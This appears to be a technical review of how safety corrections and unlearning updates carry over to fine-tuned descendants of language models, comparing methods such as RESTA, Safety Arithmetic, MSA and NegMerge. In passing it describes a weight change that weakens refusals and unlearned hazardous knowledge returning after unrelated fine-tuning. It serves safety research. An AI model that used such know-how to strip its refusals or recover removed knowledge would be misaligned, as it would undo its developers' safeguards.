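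HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the two drops in score amount to two problems and one problem. They are poor evidence that programming is either especially fragile or safe. The low-rank mathematics model's unchanged score may also hide changed answers, since the model could have failed some problems it previously solved and solved as many new ones.

Dividing a loss by the whole score makes the loss look small when the base model could already do much of the task. The English COPA score fell by 1 point out of 90, a loss of 1.1 per cent, but fine-tuning had added only 3 points, so the correction removed a third of the owner's gain. The average loss is about 20 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning across the five low-rank descendants, and about 1 per cent for the fully fine-tuned ones. The 20 per cent figure is rough because the gains are small and the tests noisy, but it is closer to what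 an owner would want to know.

DARE made little consistent difference. It reduced unsafe CATQA answers by about 1 point in the low-rank models and a third of a point in the fully fine-tuned ones. The average loss of skill, calculated the same way as before, rose from 2.41 to about 2.7 per cent in the low-rank models and from 0.47 to about 1.1 per cent in the fully fine-tuned ones. HumanEval improved by one problem in the low-rank model and got worse by two in the fully fine-tuned one, while GSM8K got worse in the first and improved in the second. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that dropping entries of τ gives the correction more room to act. But at a drop rate of 0.3, 70 per cent of the entries remain and each is about 1.4 times as large, so this is a mild test of whether fewer collisions help.

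They also varied s for the Chinese descendant. Its skill stayed close to its original level up to s = 1, by which point its safety had reached that of the base model. So the update could be applied to this descendant at more than half strength without much loss of skill.

### The same correction on other models

Two later studies used RESTA as a baseline and found much larger losses. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, repeated the five fine-tuning tasks on two other base models, which they had first trained to be safer. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, used newer base models and two tasks, sorting news articles (AG News) and questions (Yahoo Answers) by topic. The table shows RESTA's effect on the descendant's score, in per cent.

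| Study | Base model and type of fine-tuning | Test | Base | Descendant | + RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | TinyLlama 1.1B, full | GSM8K | 1.3 | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| | | XNLI, Hindi | 32.2 | 39.9 | 33.2 |
| | | HumanEval | 7.9 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| | WizardLM-7B, low-rank | GSM8K | 8.7 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| | | XNLI, Hindi | 35.9 | 40.1 | 39.2 |
| | | HumanEval | 1.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, low-rank | AG News | – | 91 | 92 |
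| | | Yahoo Answers | – | 68 | 63 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, low-rank | AG News | – | 86 | 69 |
| | | Yahoo Answers | – | 63 | 25 |

TinyLlama lost 12.2 of the 13.8 points that fine-tuning had added in mathematics. Its Hindi score fell to 33.2, which is what guessing among three answers would give. The average over its five tests dropped by only 4.4 points, because English barely changed and programming improved. An owner who looked only at this average would not know that the mathematics and Hindi descendants had become nearly useless for their purpose.

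Larger losses of skill did not always bring greater safety. The WizardLM mathematics model became worse at mathematics and no safer. Yi and colleagues report that, after the correction, its harmlessness score fell from 37.96 to 37.11 on CATQA and from −19.57 to −27.78 on BeaverTails, another set of questions. The two Llama 3.1 models lost far more accuracy than the Qwen models and regained fewer refusals. The corrected Yahoo Answers model refused 33 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench when it was derived from Llama 3.1, and 94 per cent when it was derived from Qwen2.5.

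Llama 3.1 lost more skill but did not gain more safety. This looks more like a correction that does not suit the model than a simple trade-off between safety and skill. The correction may have been too strong or contained too much besides refusal. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from answers that no longer name one of the permitted categories, which would make the model useless as a classifier even if it still understood the text.

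Zhou and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the parts of the correction that suppress general abilities. Their method, LSSF, finds the main directions in the base model's activations when it refuses harmful requests, and keeps only the part of the correction that writes to those directions. On Llama 3.1, LSSF left accuracy at 85 per cent on AG News and 64 per cent on Yahoo Answers, and the models refused at least 99 per cent of the harmful requests in each of the three safety tests. The same descendant could therefore regain its refusals without losing accuracy, so almost all of the 38-point loss under RESTA was unnecessary.

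### Removing part of the fine-tuning change

Yi and colleagues' own method, *subspace-oriented model fusion*, searches τ for the changes that made the descendant less safe and resets those parameters to their values in the safe base model, instead of adding a correction. It uses pairs of safer and less safe answers to the same question to learn a mask with one number for each parameter. In one version the numbers lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and in the other they are exactly 0 or 1. The repaired model has weights θ₀ plus the masked τ.

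| Method | TinyLlama: safety on CATQA | TinyLlama: GSM8K | WizardLM: safety on CATQA | WizardLM: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.27 | 15.1 | 37.19 | 10.3 |
| RESTA | 39.10 | 2.9 | 52.14 | 7.1 |
| Continuous mask | 46.51 | 15.5 | 70.10 | 12.2 |
| 0-or-1 mask | 43.54 | 15.2 | 77.10 | 10.5 |

The safety scores are averages over the five descendants, and GSM8K is again the mathematics descendant's own test. Both masks did better than RESTA on safety and GSM8K, although the 0-or-1 mask lowered the WizardLM programming model's HumanEval score by about a point, from 12.8 to 11.7.

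This result shows that the unsafe part of τ can be separated from much of the mathematical skill, but the method doesn't carry over directly to forgetting. Resetting parameters of τ to the base model's values restores safety because the base model is safe. If the base model contains the knowledge to be forgotten, the same reset would restore that knowledge. The reset values would have to come from the unlearned base model instead, and training the mask would require examples of outputs the model should no longer produce.

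### Subtracting only the largest entries

In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) limited the correction to the largest entries of a harmful weight change. They computed this change on the base model, set all but the top 10 per cent of its entries by absolute value to zero, and subtracted the result from the descendant. They call this step "TIES", but it uses only that method's trimming and not its vote on signs, so it subtracts entries even where this opposes τ. A second step steers the model's activations towards safe answers each time the model runs.

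They tested two mathematics models and one programming model with five sets of harmful prompts. Averaging their results over the five sets gives these percentages of unsafe answers:

| Descendant | Before | Plain subtraction | Trimmed subtraction | Trimmed, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 71.7 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 33.5 |
| LlamaMath | 47.3 | 31.4 | 21.1 | 14.9 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 77.5 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 47.4 |

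Discarding nine-tenths of the entries barely weakened the correction in two models and strengthened it in the third. With both steps applied, GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.0 to 81.0 per cent for WizardMath and from 25.6 to 24.7 per cent for LlamaMath. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so either drop could be due to chance. Hazra and colleagues give no GSM8K score for plain subtraction, so these scores don't show how much the trimming protected the models.

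A separate test suggests that dropping the small entries did protect general knowledge. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell significantly as the share of entries kept rose, which is why the paper keeps only 10 per cent. The small entries therefore seem to harm general knowledge more than they help safety. It is unclear whether this holds for a forgetting update.

In *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) came closest to the missing experiment. They subtracted one harmful weight change from five descendants of Llama 3 8B that other developers had adapted to Traditional Chinese, Japanese, German, Russian and Thai. They compared plain subtraction, DARE with a drop rate of 0.3, Safety Arithmetic, and their own method, which omits the harmful change from layers where it closely resembles the change from ordinary instruction training. Their method kept the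 changes to only about a tenth of the layers. Chen and colleagues report that it reduced harmful answers more than the alternatives did and left scores in each language about the same as before. The target was again a behaviour, and the language tests cover general abilities such as reading comprehension and common sense more than narrow expertise.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues compared plain addition, DARE and TIES as ways to combine a weight change that weakens refusals with one that teaches mathematics or programming. They used descendants of Gemma 2 9B and gave both changes the same strength.

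| Skill and test | Strength | Plain addition | DARE | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GSM8K | 0.5 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 83.9 |
| | 1.0 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 74.8 |
| Programming, HumanEval | 0.5 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| | 1.0 | 31.7 | 35.4 | 28.7 |

In mathematics, the three methods differ by about 1 point, while doubling the strength lowers the score by 9 or 10. The differences in programming at full strength are larger, but the gap between plain addition and DARE is only six problems. The loss at full strength isn't specific to removing refusals. When Chen and colleagues combined the mathematics change with the programming change instead, the GSM8K score under plain addition fell slightly more, from 83.5 to 72.5. Because both strengths rose together, the loss from the refusal change can't be separated from the loss from applying the skill change at full strength.

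### Tests that miss the damage

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) compared many repair methods on descendants of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, using the same tests for each method. One method, SCRUB, has no component that preserves skills, and it reduced a model's GSM8K score to zero. A safety test would not have revealed this, because a model that can't do anything can still score well for not doing harm. Some other methods improved skills, including one that repeats the fine-tuning with a safety constraint. It scored 8.9 points higher than the unrepaired descendants on GSM8K and 10.1 points higher on a professional law test. These figures all come from single runs.

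Their case study of a credit-risk model shows how general tests can miss a specialised failure. After fine-tuning on 1,035 loan decisions, the model's refusal rate on general safety benchmarks fell by only 4 points, but it no longer refused any prompts that asked it to break fair-lending rules. In this case fine-tuning damaged safety, but general tests could also miss damage to a skill from a forgetting update. A law firm that checked its updated model on general reading comprehension might not notice that the model had stopped recognising one kind of contract clause.

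A correction adjusted to each descendant may do less damage. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable safety adapter whose coefficients are recalibrated for each fine-tuned model. On four language tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter lowered attack success rates by 5 to 14 points with only minor changes in accuracy. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) accounts for the curvature of the loss when restoring safety. Its version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.5 on GSM8K, the highest of the methods compared, although that descendant had been fine-tuned to follow general instructions, not to do mathematics.

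### Which skills a forgetting update would put at risk

Skills that resemble the forget set are probably the most vulnerable, as the second *Harry Potter* novel was in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The safety experiments provide little evidence about this case, because mathematics, programming and translation have little in common with harmful requests. A better parallel would be a descendant that explains computer attacks to security staff. If a correction made it refuse to explain them, its owner would consider that damage, even though the correction had worked as intended.

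A correction that reaches too far may also make a model refuse harmless questions. Hazra and colleagues tested for this with innocent prompts that sound dangerous, and refusals fell from 6.1 to 2.6 per cent for WizardMath and from 10.4 to 7.4 per cent for LlamaMath. A forgetting update needs an equivalent test, using questions close to the forget set that the descendant should still be able to answer.

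Skills that need many correct steps in a row may also be fragile. If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it solves about 85 per cent of eight-step problems. At 96 per cent per step, it solves only about 72 per cent, while its accuracy on one-step questions falls by just 2 points. This would fit the GSM8K losses that Yi and colleagues found. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) also reports that one way of retraining reasoning models for safety lowered the accuracy of two of them by nearly 10 per cent, though this method trains each model further and doesn't add a precomputed difference. But GSM8K accuracy hardly changed in the experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues and by Hazra and colleagues, so models don't always get worse at long calculations.

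No ranking of skills by damage holds across these studies, and an owner can't infer the damage to one descendant from the damage to another, even if both do the same job. Skills that the base model lacked might suffer most, since they depend entirely on τ. TinyLlama fits this pattern, because its base could do almost no mathematics and could only guess in Hindi. The WizardLM programming model doesn't, because fine-tuning raised its HumanEval score from 1.2 to 12.8 and the correction left it at 12.8.

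Forgetting updates may damage skills less than safety corrections do, because many developers train them with a penalty that protects retained text, and the corrections made by negation had no such protection. However, developers may have to apply u at full strength to make the model forget enough, as McKinney and colleagues do, whereas the smallest losses reported for RESTA are at half strength. If curvature causes most of the damage, doubling s from half to full strength would roughly quadruple that damage.

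## Whether the descendant's changes cancel the forgetting

A descendant that keeps its skill after an update may also have kept the material the update was meant to remove. In the invented law-firm example, the update removed 15 points less recall from the descendant than from the base model, but the size of this difference doesn't reveal its cause. Fine-tuning may have pushed the weights against the update, changed the internal signals that the update acts on, or taught the model some of the textbook again. The cause of the unsafe answers that remained after RESTA is similarly unclear.

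### Three causes of cancellation

The simplest cause is that the fine-tuning change τ and the forgetting update move the weights in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives a textbook answer if and only if a single weight is at least 1. In the base model the weight is 1.2. The update subtracts 0.8, which leaves 0.4, and the model no longer gives the answer. If τ added 0.7, the descendant's weight is 1.9 before the update and 1.1 after it, so the descendant still answers correctly. The update lowers the weight by 0.8 in both models. Cancellation appears because recall is all or nothing, and τ had moved the descendant further above the threshold.

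The strength of this opposition depends on the relative sizes of τ and u as well as their directions. The component of τ along u is c·‖τ‖/‖u‖ times u, where c is their cosine similarity. If τ were 30 times as large as u, a cosine of −0.03 would offset 90 per cent of the update, even though the two vectors would be nearly orthogonal.

Fine-tuning can also change the activations that u acts on. Take a layer with two inputs and weights (1, 1). In the base model, a textbook question produces the activation (1, 0) at this layer, so the answer's score is 1. The update subtracts 1 from the first weight, and the score falls to 0. Now suppose fine-tuning changed only an earlier layer, so that the same question produces (0, 1) instead. The descendant's score is 1 both before and after the update. Here τ and u share no parameters, so counting sign conflicts between them would not detect this interference.

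Tang and colleagues, in *Unmerge*, give a reason to expect such misses. Each step of gradient descent on a linear layer adds a multiple of the inputs that the layer received. The total change U therefore has the form

U = CX + E

where the rows of X are the inputs seen in training, C holds coefficients, and E is an error that comes from the inputs drifting as training proceeds. For a new input h, the layer's output changes by about C(Xh). This depends on how closely h resembles the inputs that the developer's unlearning run used. Optimisers that rescale each weight separately follow the formula less exactly.

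In their experiments, which mostly remove whole classes from image classifiers, a few directions account for most of the forget set's activations at each layer. If the same is true of a language model, fine-tuning could weaken an update by moving only those directions. They also find that late layers influence forgetting the most. An update to late layers receives inputs that τ has altered in every earlier layer, so it is exposed to more of these changes than an update confined to layers 3 to 6.

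The remaining cause is the descendant's own training data. Suppose the base model answers 70 of 100 textbook questions before the update and 20 after it, a loss of 50. The law firm fine-tunes on memos that quote the textbook, and the model stores a second copy of 15 of the answers that the update removes. The descendant then answers 70 questions before the update and 35 after it, a loss of only 35, so cancellation is 15 points. If the memos instead taught 15 answers that the base model had never known, the descendant would answer 85 before and 35 after. Cancellation would then be zero, even though final recall would be the same.

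In both cases u was never meant to remove what the descendant learned from the memos. The retrained reference would have learned from them too, so by that standard this recall isn't a failure of the update, though the publisher may still object to it. Fine-tuning may also store less of a passage than expected if the base model already knows it. The base model's loss on that passage is low, so training on it again changes the weights only slightly. The updated descendant could then know less than its retrained reference.

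The owner and the developer need both the share of correct answers and a continuous score, such as the log-probability of the textbook answer, to tell the causes apart.

| Cause | Fall in the answer's score when u is added | Effect of raising s | Test that isolates the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ opposes u | About the same in both models | Restores the forgetting | Remove the part of τ that lies along u |
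| τ changes the activations | Smaller in the descendant | Little | Feed the edited layers the base model's activations for the same questions |
| Fine-tuning taught the content again | Varies with where the model stored it | Varies | Repeat the fine-tuning without the overlapping passages |

The third test is demanding but hard to avoid. Training on the same passages can push the weights against u, so comparing weights doesn't show whether the descendant relearned the material or its changes opposed u by accident. The developer and the owner would also have to run these tests together.

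### Model State Arithmetic

The most relevant experiments on moving a forgetting difference between related models are in *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of a paper on *Model State Arithmetic* (MSA). MSA is a four-step method that uses a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights from earlier in training.

1. Choose a checkpoint C from before the model saw the forget set.
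2. Fine-tune C on the forget set. The resulting weight difference is the forget vector, v_f.
3. If retained data are available, fine-tune C on a sample of the same size as the forget set to get a retain vector, v_r.
4. Build the unlearned model from the final weights θ_D as θ_D − αv_f + βv_r.

The update is therefore −αv_f + βv_r. Like the negation recipe described earlier, it subtracts what training on the forget set adds. But MSA starts from a model that hasn't yet been trained on that set, while the negation recipe starts from one that has.

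Rezaei and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a Llama model on all the authors and used the Instruct model they started from as C. Their ideal model learned only the authors to be retained. GPT-4o judged which of several candidate answers was closest to each model's output. An answer counts as forgotten if the judge doesn't choose the correct answer, and as matching the ideal if it chooses the ideal model's answer. For retained authors, choosing either the correct answer or the ideal model's answer counts as a success.

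The results in the table come from an earlier version of the paper. They are for Llama 3.1 8B on forget01, the task of forgetting two authors. *Forget quality* is the p-value from TOFU's test, which compares the model's answer probabilities with the ideal model's. A value near 1 means that the test detects no difference between them. NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains a model to avoid the forget set's answers.

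| Model | Forgotten (%) | Matches ideal (%) | Retained (%) | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2 | 2 | 100 | 0.003 |
| Ideal model | 90 | 90 | 100 | 1.00 |
| MSA | 85 | 42 | 99 | 0.0013 |
| MSA, forget vector only | 88 | 40 | 94 | 0.0012 |
| MSA, vectors from the final model | 55 | 33 | 96 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 95 | 7 | 92 | 0.92 |

A vector from the earlier checkpoint works much better than one from the final model by the judge's measures. The retain vector seems to protect knowledge of the other authors, though the model then remembers one more answer out of 40. NPO forgets the most, but its answers rarely resemble those of a model never trained on the two authors. They also share few words with the correct answers (a ROUGE score of 0.08, against 0.40 for the ideal model). TOFU's own test reverses the ranking and puts NPO far ahead. This task doesn't establish that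 either method is better, because it has only 40 questions and the two measures disagree sharply.

### Computing the update on one model and adding it to another

The harder task, forget10, removes 20 authors. For this task, Rezaei and colleagues also ran NPO, GradDiff and RMU on the earlier checkpoint and added the weight differences to the final model, a Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while training on retained data, and RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set towards random vectors.

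The final model scored 5 per cent on forgetting and 98 per cent on retention before any unlearning. The ideal model scored 82 per cent on forgetting.

| Method | Computed on the final model: forgotten (%) | Matches ideal (%) | Retained (%) | Computed on the Instruct model: forgotten (%) | Matches ideal (%) | Retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 66 | 25 | 92 | 67 | 24 | 71 |
| RMU | 85 | 10 | 97 | 77 | 19 | 77 |
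| GradDiff | 46 | 21 | 90 | 75 | 15 | 40 |
| MSA | 85 | 25 | 46 | 81 | 44 | 85 |

The transferred NPO and RMU updates kept most of their effect on the forget set, but they left retention 20 or 21 points lower than running the same method directly on the final model. The final model learned about the retained authors through its own fine-tuning, so this drop means the transferred updates damaged some of what it had learned there. GradDiff's higher forgetting score probably reflects a broken model, because the judge counts gibberish as forgotten and the transferred GradDiff update also cut the final model's separate general-knowledge score from 0.52 to 0.22. The transferred RMU update was more selective, removing 72 points of recall for the forgotten authors and 21 for the others.

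These results may understate how well an ordinary forgetting update works. NPO, RMU and GradDiff ran on a checkpoint that had never learned about the authors, so they were suppressing text that the checkpoint couldn't recall. A developer's base model has learned its forget set, so an update computed on it can target the knowledge as the model stores it. The experiment also can't measure cancellation, because the checkpoint could recall almost nothing about the authors to begin with.

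MSA shows the reverse pattern and does better with the checkpoint that lacked the knowledge. The difference is clearer on a second benchmark, RESTOR. Training on false statements about well-known people and places lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about them from 64.80 to 44.31 per cent. Subtracting a vector derived from the Instruct model raised accuracy to 63.95 per cent, while subtracting one derived from the corrupted model raised it only to 44.50 per cent.

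Rezaei and colleagues suggest that, in a model that already knows the forget set, the new vector becomes entangled with existing knowledge. The small gradients on familiar text may also contribute. A developer who plans to make u by negation would therefore do better to start from a checkpoint that predates the forget set, if one still exists. How much earlier the checkpoint is matters less, since vectors from much earlier checkpoints often still worked.

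### Forgetting after further training

In another test, Rezaei and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of C4, a collection of web text. The model therefore learned the forget set first and other material later, as an ordinary descendant does. The TOFU model serves as the base, and the C4 training produces τ.

| Model | Forgotten (%) | Matches ideal (%) | Retained (%) |
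|---|---|---|---|
| After TOFU and C4 | 48 | 24 | 66 |
| With vectors from the TOFU model | 73 | 37 | 70 |
| With vectors from the Instruct model | 83 | 45 | 70 |

The ideal model, which learned only the retained authors before the same C4 training, also scored 83 per cent on forgetting. So an update made on the TOFU model removed much of the remaining recall from its descendant without harming recall of the retained authors, and vectors from the earlier checkpoint did even better.

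Training on web text had already caused much of the forgetting. A model trained only on TOFU recalled 95 per cent of the answers about the forgotten authors, and vectors computed on that model cut this to 15 per cent. After training on C4, recall started at 52 per cent, and vectors from the TOFU model cut it to 27 per cent. The formula gives a cancellation of 80 − 25 = 55 points, but recall had already fallen 43 points before the update was added. The comparison is also rough, because the update strengths were chosen separately and the larger drop came with heavy damage to recall about the retained authors.

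In another experiment, the model trained on TOFU, then on C4, and then on TOFU again, so it learned the content to be forgotten twice. Vectors from the Instruct model still raised the forgetting score from 4 to 76 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the ideal model. A single subtraction can evidently remove content that a model has learned twice. However, the second exposure used the same text, whereas a law firm's memos would paraphrase a textbook and mix it with other material.

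None of these experiments tests a task-specialised descendant. C4 is general text, and the experiments don't measure how well a descendant keeps a skill such as programming or reading contracts. Rezaei and colleagues also chose α and β separately for each target, using held-out forget questions and comparisons with the ideal model. The best α could vary a lot. For forget01, one set of experiments used an α of 3.5 with the Instruct checkpoint and 1 with the base model Instruct was trained from. A descendant's owner has neither the forget questions nor the ideal model, and would have to use the strength the developer recommended.

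### Separate updates for inheriting classifiers

Liu and colleagues compute a new difference for each descendant instead of sending them all the same one. Their method uses the *Fisher value* of a parameter, which is the average squared slope of the model's log-probability with respect to that parameter. A large value means predictions on the chosen data are sensitive to the parameter.

For parameter l in the last layer, let Aₗ be the ancestor's Fisher value on the forget set and Dₗ the descendant's value on its own training data. If Aₗ/Dₗ is above a threshold, the method multiplies the descendant's weight by

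min(k·Dₗ/Aₗ, η)

where k and η are constants. Otherwise the weight stays as it is. With k = 1 and η = 1, a parameter whose forget-set value is 20 times its ordinary value shrinks to a twentieth of its size. If fine-tuning had doubled that weight, the method would subtract twice as much. A fixed u can't adjust in this way, so opposition in the weights is less of a problem here.

The ancestor's developer only has to share the values Aₗ, and each owner can do the rest without seeing the forget set. Liu and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers in four kinds of inheritance, including transfer learning and the gradual addition of new classes. These are the average accuracies:

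| Dataset | Classes removed | Forgotten classes (%) | Retained classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | One | 0 | 94.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Several | 1.93 | 86.01 |
| TinyImageNet | One | 0 | 79.49 |
| TinyImageNet | Several | 0.21 | 83.54 |

Some models were damaged much more severely than the averages indicate. In one sequence of DenseNet161 models on TinyImageNet, each descendant learned additional classes. Removing ten classes left accuracy on the retained classes at 85.95 per cent in the first model and at 54.61 and 45.46 per cent in two of its descendants. Retrained versions of all three scored 99.99 per cent, so nearly all of the loss was collateral damage. ResNet18 models in the same experiment kept an accuracy of at least 97 per cent. Liu and colleagues link such differences to the size of the last layer, which is 4.3 times as large in DenseNet161 as in ResNet18.

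The transfer-learning experiment separates two of the causes of cancellation. Fine-tuning changed only the descendants' last layer, so for any given image that layer received the same activations as in the ancestor. The training data included the ancestor's classes as well as new ones, so the descendants were trained on the forgotten classes again. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten classes still fell to zero in every ResNet18 model. The exception was AlexNet, where removing ten classes left accuracy on them at 20.28 per cent in the ancestor and both descendants. Since accuracy was the same in all three, inheritance probably didn't cause the incomplete forgetting.

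Making a classifier forget a class is fairly easy, because shrinking its last-layer weights can stop it from naming the class even if its earlier layers still recognise the images. A language model's last layer has outputs for words or parts of words, and suppressing those would not remove what the model learned from one textbook. Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy on the training images, so the retained scores don't show how well the models handle new images.

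### Fine-tuning an unlearned model

More researchers have tested the opposite order, where the developer unlearns a model first and someone fine-tunes it afterwards. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* compares the directions of the changes in Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model, after unlearning hazardous knowledge from WMDP. The fine-tuning change is called τᵤ when training starts from the unlearned model instead of the original. The paper's method, ILU, adds a penalty to NPO that is meant to make the unlearned model less sensitive to later training.

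| Method | Cosine of u and τ | Cosine of u and τᵤ | Cosine of τ and τᵤ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | −0.92 | −0.41 | 0.16 |
| NPO with ILU | −0.64 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Later fine-tuning moves partly against the forgetting update made with NPO, but nearly orthogonally to the one made with ILU. The paper attributes ILU's longer-lasting forgetting to this difference.

The cosine of −0.92 is surprisingly large in magnitude. If the entries followed a joint normal distribution, their signs would conflict at about 87 per cent of parameters. Yet the same paper describes school mathematics as unrelated to WMDP because their task vectors have a cosine near zero, so it would be unwise to assume such strong opposition in other models.

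The recall results are easier to interpret. They are averaged over six fine-tuning runs, on tasks such as mathematics and news classification, and over three points in each run. The original model's accuracy on the biology questions was 64 per cent before fine-tuning and averaged 63 per cent during it.

| Method | Accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | Average accuracy during fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
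| RMU | 32 | 58 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 |
| RMU with ILU | 32 | 35 |
| NPO with ILU | 44 | 44 |

RMU's advantage over the original model shrank from 32 points to 5, and NPO's from 16 to 10. None of the six tasks taught biology, so direct relearning can't explain the recovery. When the model was fine-tuned on the forget set itself, only one pass over 60 examples returned the RMU model to 64 per cent. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, fine-tuning on an unrelated pronoun test raised the NPO model's score for verbatim recall from 2.53 to 57.27, almost the 58.40 measured before unlearning.

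Training after unlearning can undo an update in a way that adding u to a finished τ can't. Suppose the loss on the descendant's task is quadratic, with second derivatives H, and gradient descent takes t steps of size η. Starting from the original base gives θ₀ + τ. Starting from the unlearned base gives

θ₀ + τ + (I − ηH)ᵗu

Plain addition leaves all of u in place, whereas later training shrinks only the parts of u that affect the task loss. In a direction where η times the curvature is 0.01, about 5 per cent of u remains after 300 steps. τᵤ can therefore oppose u even if τ doesn't, because training reduces the error that u introduced.

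Real networks aren't quadratic, but experiments that fine-tune after unlearning probably still overstate the cancellation to expect from plain addition. They probably also understate the damage to the skill, because fine-tuning can repair it. After fine-tuning, the RMU models averaged 82.43 per cent on the six tasks, almost the same as the original model's 82.50. A descendant that receives u after its training gets no such repair, and fine-tuning it again to repair the skill may bring back some of the forgotten material.

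## Ways of combining the two changes, and which side each protects

A descendant's owner could try to prevent the damage by altering the forgetting update before adding it, instead of repairing the descendant afterward with more fine-tuning. The rules below are ways to do this, but researchers tested most of them on related problems, such as removing a class from an image model or merging several deletions, and not on adding a data-deletion update to a descendant.

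### One pair of vectors under six rules

For example, suppose a layer has three weights and one output. The fine-tuning change is τ = (3, 1, 0) and the forgetting update is u = (−2, 0, −2). The descendant's task uses the input (1, 1, 0), and the forget set uses (1, 0, 1). Plain addition lowers the forget output by 4, as the developer intended. It also lowers the task output by 2, which harms the task if fine-tuning had made that output correct. The two changes conflict in sign only at the first weight, which both inputs use.

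| Rule | Change to the descendant's weights | Task output | Forget output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (−2, 0, −2) | −2 | −4 |
| Halve u | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| Keep τ at the conflict | (0, 0, −2) | 0 | −2 |
| Keep u at the conflict | (−5, 0, −2) | −5 | −7 |
| Weight u by importance | (−1, 0, −2) | −1 | −3 |
| Project u away from the task input | (−1, 1, −2) | 0 | −3 |

Keeping τ's entry where the two conflict protects the task completely but loses half the forgetting. TIES also keeps τ's entry here because it is larger. Keeping u's entry instead removes τ's entry of 3, so the first weight moves by −5 from its fine-tuned value and task performance drops far more than under plain addition.

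Importance weighting halves u at the first weight, which matters equally to both inputs, and leaves u unchanged at the third, which matters only to the forget input. Projection removes the part of u that lies along the task input. This changes the second weight, where u was zero.

Someone who knew both inputs could find a better combined change than any in the table. The change (−2, 2, −2) leaves the task output unchanged and lowers the forget output by the full 4. But the owner usually has only the task input, and the developer only the forget input. If the two inputs were identical, no change to the weights could lower the forget output without also lowering the task output.

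### Scaling the update

The simplest adjustment is to change the coefficient s. Near a minimum of the task loss, damage grows roughly with s², while forgetting grows roughly with s as long as recall responds smoothly. In the law-firm example, the full update lowered contract skill by 7 points and recall by 35. Half the update would lower them by about 1.75 and 17.5 points. This halves the damage per point of forgetting, but the descendant would still answer 48.5 per cent of the textbook questions.

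Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested such a coefficient on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on all the authors. They also fine-tuned the original models on only the authors to be forgotten, and subtracted the resulting weight change from the models trained on all of them. The removal vector is therefore computed from the base and applied to a separately fine-tuned model, as it would be for a descendant. Here, however, the model learned the forget set during fine-tuning, since the base had never seen it.

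With the 1-billion-parameter model, a single coefficient s gave reasonable results at its best value, but small changes to s affected the results greatly. This makes s hard to choose for a descendant model, because choosing it well requires both a test of the skill, which the owner has, and a test of recall, which the developer has.

A general test can also make a large coefficient look safer than it is. In *CATA*, which removes classes from the original CLIP model, a stronger update lowered accuracy on the forgotten classes and left overall ImageNet accuracy fairly stable. But average accuracy across ImageNet and other image collections fell once the update became too strong.

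### Sign agreement among forgetting vectors

A developer can also make u more selective before publishing it. Kim, Han and Choe (2024) observe in *NegMerge* that negation depends heavily on how the developer fine-tuned on the forget set. With CLIP, accuracy on the material to be forgotten varied by up to 15 percentage points between training settings. They therefore use all the runs, usually between 10 and 30, instead of choosing one. They keep an entry only if every run moved that parameter in the same direction, and set the other entries to zero. Then they average what remains and subtract the average from the base model.

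This method was tested on eight image collections, at a strength that kept ImageNet accuracy near 60 per cent. In the smallest CLIP model, it lowered average accuracy on the collections from 48.13 to 20.76 per cent, compared with 23.63 for the best single vector, 22.50 for a simple average of the vectors and 26.21 for TIES. TIES therefore produced less forgetting than the simple average, which ignores signs.

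Kim and colleagues then separated the agreeing entries from the conflicting ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on the collection to be forgotten.

| Entries subtracted | Cars | Textures | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 43.9 | 63.3 |
| All | 31.7 | 29.6 | 51.4 |
| Only those with conflicting signs | 40.2 | 31.9 | 58.3 |
| Only those with agreeing signs | 27.4 | 27.2 | 47.2 |

They conjecture that the agreeing entries concern the forget set and that the conflicting ones mostly reflect the training settings. The agreeing entries do work better, removing 16.7 points of accuracy on textures when used alone. But the conflicting entries can't be irrelevant, since they removed 12 points on their own.

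In these tests, five forgetting runs agreed in sign at 19 to 23 per cent of parameters, and thirty runs at 7 to 10 per cent. If signs were independent, the figures would be about 6 per cent and almost zero. A vector that keeps only the entries on which all thirty runs agree would have few conflicts with τ. Even if τ had changed every weight, unrelated signs would conflict at no more than 5 per cent of parameters. However, Kim and colleagues compare forgetting runs only with each other, so an entry on which all of them agree may still be needed for a descendant's task.

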